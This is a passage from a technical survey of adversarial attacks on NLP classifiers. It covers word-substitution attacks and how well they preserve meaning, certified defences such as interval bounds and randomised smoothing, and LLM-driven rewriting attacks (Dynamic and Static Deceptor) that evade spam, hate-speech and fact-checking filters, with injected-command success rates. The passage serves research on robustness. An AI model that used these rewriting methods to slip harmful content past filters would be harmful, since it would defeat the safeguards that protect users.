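Morris and colleagues then used readers' ratings to set the attack's filters. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement, based on workers' ratings of word pairs. With that limit in place, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. Readers agreed on average that the examples at 0.98 kept their meaning. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, applies both limits and rejects any replacement that adds an error according to LanguageTool. It otherwise searches as TextFooler does. TextFooler's minimum word similarity was much lower. Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report 0.5.

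The results against BERT were:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |

Judges also distinguished the altered texts from real reviews less often, 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. Even with these filters, the Yelp examples scored just below the proposed minimum of 4.

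In some of the surviving examples, the classifier is plainly wrong. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films". It is less clear that BERT was wrong on many of TextFooler's examples. In one review, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and in another a story "powerful enough" to grip the audience became "pompous enough". BERT switched both labels from positive to negative, and a reader might well do the same.

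To see which filter mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time. The success rates were:

| Filter removed | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Grammar checker | 11.6% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 28.7% | 22.9% | 45.0% |
| Word similarity | 52.9% | 74.6% | 87.1% |

The limit on word similarity blocked most of the attacks. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to about TextFooler's level, even though the 0.98 limit on sentence similarity still applied. IMDB reviews are long, so replacing one word barely changes the vector for the whole review.

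### Separating the search from the constraints

TextFooler had appeared to beat the genetic attack, but it also had looser filters. Its minimum word similarity was 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods under the same constraints, against BERT on 1,000 movie reviews:

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Queries per review |
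|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The 91.1% comes from this comparison alone and isn't interchangeable with the 86.6% given earlier for TextFooler on the same dataset. Under equal constraints, the genetic search did slightly better than the greedy one but used more than 40 times as many queries. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search method. If a paper introduces a new search and looser constraints together, readers can't tell from its success rate whether the search is better.

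### A robust model or an over-strict filter?

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. But attacks would also rarely succeed if the filter discarded good replacements along with bad ones. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) agree that BERT is robust but object to the limits of 0.9 and 0.98. The average rating reaches "agree" at those limits, but readers accept some individual replacements that score well below them.

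Hauser and colleagues tried looser limits. They first corrected TextFooler's sentence check to compare each version with the original text instead of the previous version. That correction alone cut the success rate against BERT from 85.0% to about 25% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on short Yelp reviews. When they also raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.8 and the minimum sentence similarity from 0.88 to 0.90, the rates fell to 7.5% and 11.1%. (The sentence limits aren't comparable with TFAdjusted's 0.98, which applies to a different encoder.) BERT's measured robustness therefore depends heavily on the limits researchers choose, and there is no single correct setting.

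They also asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that individual replacements preserved the meaning, showing each with a few words of context. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, another attack that uses BERT to suggest words.

From these shares, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many whole texts were valid. They counted a text as valid only if every replacement in it was. If a share q of replacements is valid and each is independent of the others, a text with i replacements is valid with probability qⁱ. Averaging over the number of replacements gives

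P(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful examples with i replacements. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so the probability is 24% with one replacement, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The overall estimate was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

This test is strict, because one doubtful word disqualifies a whole text even if the correct label is still obvious. But Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is probably generous, since readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. The replacement words are also often rare in the training data. On AG's News, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times, and the median word it inserted 18 times.

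If few word swaps preserve meaning and grammar, people should struggle to find them too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw the classifier's score after each round of changes, and the words that mattered most to it were highlighted. They succeeded in 86% of cases when they could make any replacement, and in 48.8% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

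Other people then rated the sentiment of the results. Only 58% of the workers' successful examples kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Both percentages exclude texts rated exactly in the middle of the scale. The two sets didn't differ significantly in how natural they seemed. Multiplying 48.8% by 58% suggests that people found a sentiment-preserving example for roughly 28% of the reviews. That is about twice TFAdjusted's success rate on IMDB, although the classifiers differed and the raters judged only sentiment, not meaning as a whole. Valid examples therefore seem uncommon, but not as rare as TFAdjusted's results imply. The workers also tried far fewer versions than an algorithm does, making about 11 queries per successful example compared with TextFooler's 515. Mozes and colleagues suggest that restricting changes to single words may be unrealistic even for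 people, and that attacks on whole phrases may be a better way to find valid examples.

### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

A long review can keep its sentiment even when one word is replaced with its opposite. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", so the film became "one of the neatest movies" the writer had ever seen. Raters still gave the review the most negative score possible. It therefore counts as a valid adversarial example by the usual measure, even though the altered sentence means the opposite of the original.

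Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured labels, meaning and suspicion separately. They showed 378 people more than 3,000 texts, none longer than 50 words, from three sentiment datasets and nine attacks. Selected results were:

| Texts | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
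| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Participants gave 28.1% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. They labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, but found most of them suspicious and gave them middling ratings for preserving meaning. They labelled BAE's texts little better than chance, so the classifier's "errors" on such texts are weak evidence about its robustness. The genetic attack was rated higher than TextFooler for preserving meaning, the reverse of what Morris and colleagues found, but this was a later version that could change at most 20% of the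 words.

The same study casts doubt on automatic grammar checks. Participants who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, but LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. LanguageTool finds no new errors in TFAdjusted's examples, but readers might still find some. Clarity was a better guide to whether participants suspected that a computer had altered a text. They suspected this of 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

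More careful attack settings can help reworded texts keep their meaning. *PromptRobust* (2023) tuned each attack to preserve meaning before using it to alter instructions for language models. Five volunteers then judged a sample of 100 altered prompts and found at least 85% acceptable.

### When a text may look odd

Someone spreading fake news needs text that gets past a detector and still convinces readers. Other attackers don't need to hide their changes from readers. Morris and colleagues give the example of a person who uploads an illegal PDF. The people who download it know it has been altered, but don't mind as long as they can still read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that suspicion also doesn't matter if the attacked system neither involves nor affects people.

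Training is another exception. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) accepts noticeable errors in examples used only to make a model more robust. The label must still be correct, or the model learns from wrong answers. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the 9,595 MR training reviews, and TFAdjusted produced 825. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to the training data, BERT became slightly less accurate on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's examples made it slightly more accurate. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement, but results varied so much between training runs that it may have been chance.

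### Can a model certify meaning?

Most attacks use a second model, usually a sentence encoder, to judge whether the meaning is kept, and that model can be wrong. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives the pair "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scores their similarity at 0.93, above TextFooler's minimum of 0.88. An entailment classifier correctly changed its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but an attack would still record a success. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example because it fools the model that checks meaning.

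To measure how often this happens, Morris ran two attacks at a range of similarity thresholds. One replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier. The other replaced at least three words with antonyms and succeeded if the encoder's score stayed above the threshold. As the threshold falls, a good filter lets through many synonym examples before many antonym examples. Morris plotted one success rate against the other and scaled the area under the curve to between 0 and 1, with higher values for better filters. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine combinations of dataset and classifier. BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, scored lower in every case.

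The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and Morris infers from this that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier. That holds only if WordNet synonyms preserve the meaning. Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted only 13% of the replacements PWWS took from WordNet, so the share of real errors is probably lower.

Encoders are especially unreliable at comparing texts that share most of their words, which is what word substitution produces. Morris tested the Universal Sentence Encoder on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. The encoder ranked a true paraphrase above a false one about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. On ordinary pairs of questions from Quora, the figure was 83%. Hauser and colleagues did find that readers accepted more replacements as similarity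 scores rose. But no score threshold separates all valid texts from invalid ones.

Testing for entailment in both directions is stricter, because each text must follow from the other. "Two women are standing" doesn't follow from "Two men are sitting", however close their vectors are. *D-Judge* (2026) compared this test with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 on 100 rewritten chatbot responses. People had judged whether each rewrite gave the same amount of usable information as the original, and they had said yes for 90% of those the entailment test accepted. The test was also more accurate overall than the similarity threshold. But word substitution can fool entailment models too, as TextFooler's attack on SNLI showed.

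Researchers also ask large language models whether two texts mean the same thing. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 as a judge alongside human raters. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates reworded texts, combines a language model's verdict with the edit distance, because a judge may approve any text that is nearly identical to the original. Its judge also tended to report a changed message when the tool put a persona or an emotional appeal in front of an otherwise unchanged task. Using such judges avoids having to choose a similarity threshold, but they can also be attacked. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten such judges and found no model family that was robust throughout.

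## Guarantees against word substitution

A defender can train a classifier to resist word substitution and test it against known attacks, but a new attack may still work. Certified robustness is a proof that no edit in a stated set changes the model's output on a given input, which rules out any attack that uses only those edits. For word substitution, the set usually contains every possible combination of replacements from fixed synonym lists.

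### Defences without a proof

The simplest form of adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The small gain that Jin and colleagues reported from this on short movie reviews may have been chance, and Morris and colleagues found no significant gain on the same dataset. In 2021, Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT under equal attack limits. Some of the accuracies were:

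| Defence | News, no attack | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Added adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

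Adding adversarial examples to the training data doubled BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack on news articles, but hardly helped against BERT-Attack on IMDB reviews. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, found a similar difference between news and IMDB with the PWWS attack. Adversarial training raised an LSTM's accuracy under attack from 63.0% to 72.8% on news, but only from 26.3% to 29.3% on IMDB, where it made a convolutional network slightly worse.

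Li and colleagues point out that the number of possible rewordings of a text grows exponentially with its length, so added examples cover only a tiny share of them. This is consistent with the weak results on long reviews.

FreeLB changes word vectors instead of words, so the defender needs no synonym list. At each training step it looks for a small change δ to the vectors X that raises the loss L, then adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss at that point:

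min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Li and colleagues found that the usual limit ε was too small. Their version, FreeLB++, drops the limit and takes more search steps. It was the best of the eleven defences against TextFooler on both datasets, but even with it, BERT still got about half of the texts wrong.

Synonym encoding gives every synonym in a group the same vector before training, so a swap within the group leaves the model's input unchanged. Random substitution replaces some words with random synonyms each time the model processes a text, in training and in use. Wang and Wang compared the two methods under the PWWS attack, taking the figures for synonym encoding from the paper that introduced it. On IMDB, an LSTM's accuracy under attack was 77.3% with encoding and 82.2% with random substitution. For a convolutional network on news articles, the figures were 67.6%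 and 89.9%.

These gains are much larger than those from adversarial training. However, part of the advantage of random substitution may come from noise. The model's scores vary from one query to the next, which makes it harder for an attack to rank words by small changes in score.

### What a certificate claims

A certificate for a text X with the correct label y states that

f(X′) = f(X) = y for every X′ in S(X),

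where S(X) is the set of texts that the synonym lists allow. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, measure certified accuracy, the share of test texts that a model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. Unlike after-attack accuracy, which is an upper bound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, as long as the attacker keeps to the lists.

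Word substitutions can produce too many versions of a text for anyone to prove a classifier robust by testing each one. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

For a very simple classifier, there is a shortcut. Take an invented one that adds up a weight for each word and a constant of −0.3, and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "A gripping honest film". The word "a" has a weight of 0 and no synonyms, and the other words have these weights:

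| Word | Weight | Allowed synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| gripping | 1.2 | absorbing (0.9), tense (0.1) |
| honest | 0.5 | frank (−0.2), sincere (0.6) |
| film | 0 | movie (−0.1) |

The original scores 1.2 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.3 = 1.4. Because the score is a sum, the lowest-scoring of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions uses the word with the lowest weight at each position. That version, "A tense frank movie", scores 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.5. The classifier labels it negative, so the review gets no certificate.

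Removing "tense" from the list leaves 12 versions. The lowest-scoring, with "absorbing", "frank" and "movie", gets 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = +0.3. All 12 are positive, so the review gets a certificate. The classifier has not changed, and an attacker who writes "A tense frank film" still gets a negative label, with a score of −0.4. A short list makes certificates easier to obtain but leaves out words that an attacker might use, while a long one may include words that readers would reject as synonyms.

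### Interval bound propagation

The shortcut fails for a neural network, because its later layers combine the words and the worst synonym at one position can depend on the words elsewhere. Jia and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every value inside the network. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), by Huang and colleagues, applies the same technique. It works as follows:

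1. For each position in the text, collect the vectors of all the allowed words. Record the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the lowest and highest output that any point in the boxes could produce. For the lowest output, use the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight.
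3. Repeat this for each layer, using the ranges from the layer before.
4. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the text gets a certificate.

Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that language models need. The range of a product of two values runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their end points. In a softmax, which turns scores into shares, the largest possible share for a word c combines its own highest score u with the lowest scores l of all the others:

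exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(l_j))

With these rules, the method also covers LSTMs and attention layers.

The ranges are always valid but can be much too wide. Suppose "honest" has the vector (0.2, 0.1) and "frank" the vector (0.5, 0.7). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.7 in the second. A unit that doubles the first coordinate and subtracts the second has a computed range from 2 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.3 to 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, yet both words give 0.3. The extra width comes from points such as (0.2, 0.7), which lie in the box but match neither word.

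Later layers widen these ranges further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers and that the method gave no usable result for BERT.

Training can keep the ranges narrower. Jia and colleagues minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the loss,

(1 − κ) · loss + κ · upper bound,

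and raised κ gradually from 0. They also began with boxes shrunk to the original word and let them grow to full size. An extra layer learned to rearrange the word vectors so that each group of synonyms fitted its box more closely.

On IMDB, models with certified training reached 75% accuracy against an attacker who searched the allowed substitutions, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training that included altered texts. On the entailment dataset SNLI, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71%, so certified training improved accuracy only slightly more than including altered texts did.

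Training for these guarantees lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports that a convolutional network trained with interval bounds correctly classified 81.7% of unaltered IMDB reviews, compared with 89.7% after ordinary training. For an LSTM sorting Yahoo! questions into ten topics, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

The convex hull is a tighter shape than the box because it contains only weighted averages of the synonyms' vectors. In the example, it is the straight line from "honest" to "frank", and the unit's output is 0.3 everywhere on it. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained models on the most damaging points they could find in the hull, a method they call ASCC. On IMDB, an LSTM trained this way was 77.1% accurate under PWWS, compared with 59.6% for one trained with interval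 bounds. But ASCC provides no certificate, because its search may miss the worst point.

### Randomised smoothing

SAFER needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of a text with random word replacements, has the model label each copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies only to this voting classifier, not to the original model on its own.

Let g(X, c) be the probability that the model gives the label c to a random copy of X. If an attacker changes X to X′, the random copies change too, but many possible copies of X′ are also possible copies of X. The proof measures this overlap. Each word has a replacement set, from which the random copies draw, and this set is separate from the list of synonyms available to the attacker. If the replacement sets of "honest" and "frank" each contain 100 words and share 90, their overlap is 0.9. For each word in the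 text, let q be the smallest overlap with any synonym the attacker may use. When the attacker may change all L words, the bound is

|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X, where q_X = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L.

In the worst case, the correct label y loses q_X and the second most common label gains q_X. The text therefore gets a certificate if

g(X, y) − g(X, second label) > 2 · q_X.

Suppose that the overlap is 0.9 for "gripping", 0.95 for "honest" and 1 for the other words. Then q_X = 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, and the required lead is 0.29. If the model labels 80% of the copies positive and 20% negative, the lead is 0.60 and the proof succeeds. Small gaps add up in a longer text. With an overlap of 0.99 at each of 100 positions, q_X is 0.634 and the required lead is 1.27, which is impossible because the lead cannot exceed 1.

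Ye and colleagues avoid most of these gaps through their choice of replacement sets. They link words that are synonyms, synonyms of synonyms and so on into groups. If a group has fewer than K words, every word in it uses the whole group as its replacement set, so the overlap is exactly 1. In larger groups, each word uses its K closest neighbours. A larger K makes the votes more stable, but the random copies then contain more words that don't fit. For a convolutional network on IMDB, the results were:

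| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 88.47% | 88.48% | 88.09% | 84.83% | 67.54% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58% | 77.32% | 81.16% | 79.98% | 65.13% |

The probabilities g cannot be computed exactly, so Ye and colleagues estimate them from a sample of copies. They then certify a text only if a statistical test rejects the possibility that it fails the condition. Unlike an interval bound, a smoothing certificate can therefore be wrong, with a small probability, such as 1%, that the defender sets in advance. With more copies, the defender can set a lower error probability or certify texts with a narrower lead, but each copy requires another run of the model.

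With K = 100 and a convolutional network, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was slightly higher than that of the interval methods of Jia and colleagues (79.74%) and Huang and colleagues (78.74%). On Amazon reviews, SAFER reached only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% and 12.36% for the interval methods. The larger advance was on BERT, where SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. In the same tests, TextFooler reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

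### Reordering, insertion and deletion

A synonym certificate doesn't apply if the attacker adds, removes or moves a word. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to these edits by matching the random noise to each one:

- For substitution, the noise picks close synonyms more often than distant ones. For "good", it chooses "excellent" more often than "admirable".
- For reordering, it shuffles words within groups.
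- For insertion, it shuffles the whole text and adds random numbers to the word vectors.
- For deletion, it shuffles the whole text and blanks out each word with a fixed probability.

Each text gets a certified radius, the largest total change that the proof covers. For reordering, the radius is λ · (p_A − p_B), where λ grows with the size of the shuffled groups, p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's share of votes, and p_B is an upper bound on the second-place label's share. If λ is 50 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, an attacker can move words by a total of 40 positions without changing the label. For substitution, the radius limits the sum of the synonyms' ranks. If a 50-word text has a radius of 200, an attacker can replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms without changing the label.

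Shuffling the whole text prevents the voting classifier from using word order, because any starting order produces the same distribution of random copies. That may do little harm when sorting news by topic, but it would matter for a task such as entailment.

Zhang and colleagues tested 500 texts from each dataset, with 100,000 random copies per text and 99.9% confidence. The certified accuracies for BERT at the lowest noise level were:

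| Dataset | Substitution, SAFER | Substitution, Text-CRS | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The table where they report these percentages does not give a radius. In their other tests, certified accuracy fell as the radius grew and dropped abruptly to zero beyond a certain point, so it is unclear how many edits a typical certificate in the table covers.

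Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues measured between 82.4% and 84.8% on IMDB for CISS, a method that combines intervals with smoothing. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which introduced CISS, reports 76.45% on the same dataset.

### When the attacker uses other synonyms

Most of these methods assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Li and colleagues tested defenses without that assumption by building the defender's and attacker's lists from different word vectors. On news articles attacked with TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy was 46.6% when it used the attacker's list and 31.8% when it used a different one. For ASCC, the figures were 39.0% and 28.2%.

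SAFER's proof covers only words on its own list, so these figures don't contradict it. The figures also come from averaging the model's scores over the random copies, whereas the proof is for counting votes. With votes, and still without the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the difficulty of the attacker's search. Nearly all the copies get the same label, so a single replacement rarely changes the vote count, and an attack that relies on falling scores stops. They therefore recommend averaged scores for comparing defences.

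### Growth bounds and the size of certified models

A more recent approach limits how fast a model's output can change. In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues combined two such limits. The first, M, is an upper bound on the slope of each output with respect to each input coordinate. The second, T, is an upper bound on the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If an attacker moves the word vectors by δ, output i changes by at most

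Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_{j,k} T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

Their method, S-GBT, penalizes large values of M and T in the training loss so that the model learns to respond more smoothly.

The formula doesn't support Bouri and colleagues' claim that the curvature term gives tighter certificates. M already limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself if the straight line between the two inputs stays in that region. Adding the second sum can only make the bound looser. Any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training.

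The results also need care. The paper reports "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7%, but this is accuracy under three attacks on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. It is not the share of texts with a proof. Multiplying it by the accuracy without an attack gives a rough figure for all texts. For a convolutional network under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of replacements, the comparison with the slope penalty alone is:

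| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy, no attack | Under attack, correctly classified texts | Under attack, all texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Slope | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| IMDB | Slope and curvature | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Slope | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Slope and curvature | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |

The estimated gain on Yahoo! Answers shrinks from 23.4 percentage points to about 8, and on IMDB the curvature penalty makes the network slightly worse overall. The penalty works better on an LSTM, where IMDB accuracy without an attack falls by only about one point.

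The S-GBT tests used small models: an LSTM with a hidden size of 64 and a one-layer convolutional network. Jia and colleagues certified similar models in 2019. The largest model certified in any of these studies is a 12-layer version of BERT, and all of its certificates rely on smoothing. Smoothing could in principle work on a much larger language model, since it requires only the model's labels. But at 100,000 random copies per text, certifying 500 texts would take 50 million runs of the model.

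## Language models used as text classifiers

The classifiers in the previous sections were mostly small models, each trained for one task. A developer can now build a classifier by giving a large language model an instruction, such as "Is this message spam? Answer yes or no." Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

### What changes when a prompt replaces training

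A large language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but many services return only the generated text. Without those probabilities, an attacker needs a hard-label method or another way of finding edits.

The label also depends on how the developer words the instruction. *From Insight to Exploit* compared two prompts for detecting injected commands, which are instructions hidden in the text the model has to classify. With the first prompt, taken from earlier work, the model had to decide whether the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would let a message through to a superintelligent chatbot. It flagged 91.89% of the spam messages that contained no injected command, probably because spam is objectionable anyway. With a simpler prompt, the model flagged none of these messages.

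Large language models handle odd wording well. PromptAttack, a 2023 method, uses a language model to alter a text by adding typos and random characters, swapping synonyms or paraphrasing. In one paper's tests, it fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on at most 1.15% of the texts in any dataset.

A language model can also give different answers to the same input. It normally picks each token at random, weighted by the computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but the computation can vary slightly with the server's other simultaneous requests. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. One-word labels vary less than long texts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026)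 found that the variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

An attack pushes its inputs towards the borderline range, where a language model's label can vary between runs, so an edit can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose a filter gives a borderline message the wrong label in 5% of runs. An attacker who tries 20 edits that have no effect still has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one apparent success.

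### Attacks written by language models

*From Insight to Exploit* (November 2025) introduced an attack in which language models rewrite the whole text. In Dynamic Deceptor, one model plays several roles under different prompts:

1. The target model labels the text. The attack goes ahead only if the label is correct.
2. A reasoning model explains the label, for example by pointing to the phrase "free offer" in a spam message.
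3. A "red" model turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
4. An attacking model follows the instructions.
5. A similarity checker scores the rewrite against the original from 1 to 10, and the target model labels it.

The attack succeeds if the label flips and the similarity score is at least 7 for GPT-4o or 6 for Llama-3-70B. Otherwise the results go back to the reasoning model, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor skips steps 2 and 3 and tells the attacking model only whether its last attempt met the two conditions. On GPT-4o, Static Deceptor cost about 1.5 cents per text and Dynamic Deceptor cost 7 cents.

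All the test texts belonged to the class that a filter should catch. The victim models were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, and each also wrote the attacks on itself. The success rates were:

| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| 300 texts from a second spam dataset | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
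| 100 hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| 100 severely toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 false political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

Injected commands had success rates of 38% to 100% on Llama-3-70B, but no more than 6% on GPT-4o. The paper attributes the difference to GPT-4o's training to prioritize a developer's instructions over text from users.

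The weak point of these results is the check on whether the altered texts kept their meaning. A language model did the scoring, and the paper reports no human ratings. In one example, the attack turned "You have an important customer service announcement from PREMIER" into a notice about changes to a monthly subscription. A sentence encoder gave the two texts a similarity of only 0.29. The paper argues that such encoders are unreliable, since the same one gave 0.82 to a pair of sentences that called a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". That objection is fair, but the new message still makes claims that the original did not.

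The problem is worse for hate speech. For one tweet that rated a woman out of ten, the red model generated a prompt for a "respectful and non-objectifying" version. The rewrite replaced the insult with "this person", so a classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may be correct. In a political example, a claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a loan guarantee became a claim that he "supported" it, which is easier to defend.

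Rewritten spam can still work when its details change, because the spammer only needs the reader to call a number or follow a link. The spam results are therefore more convincing, although the attack often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer would have to restore the links and numbers, and the filter might then catch the message.

Dynamic Deceptor's successful examples also fooled other classifiers between 68% and 100% of the time. The attack may transfer well, but a tweet that is no longer hateful would also get past every classifier.

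The paper does not report the error rate on unaltered inputs. It appears to report two attack success rates for GPT-4o on toxic comments at the same minimum similarity, 75% and 69%, so a difference of a few points between attacks is weak evidence that one is more effective.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewrites against fact-checkers that look up evidence before judging a claim. GPT-4o reworded political claims, with ten attempts per claim and only a true-or-false verdict as feedback. The rewrites fooled a system built on GPT-4o-mini 40.34% of the time, one built on Qwen2-VL-72B 30.35% and Perplexity's Sonar 19.95%. Four older attacks, including TextFooler, reached at most 3.90%. Those attacks need scores, so the researchers ran them on a substitute model and then tested the altered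 claims on the fact-checkers. The older attacks' lower success rates therefore reflect poor transfer between models as well as the type of edit.

The rewrites had to pass two checks by language models and two similarity thresholds, which the researchers set using three people's judgements of 200 pairs. No one rated the successful rewrites, which were longer than the originals and used more words such as "reportedly" and "might". Such words can weaken a false claim until it is arguably true. When GPT-4o simplified each claim before it reached the fact-checker, the attack's success rate on the three systems fell by between 48% and 65%.

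### What moved Jev

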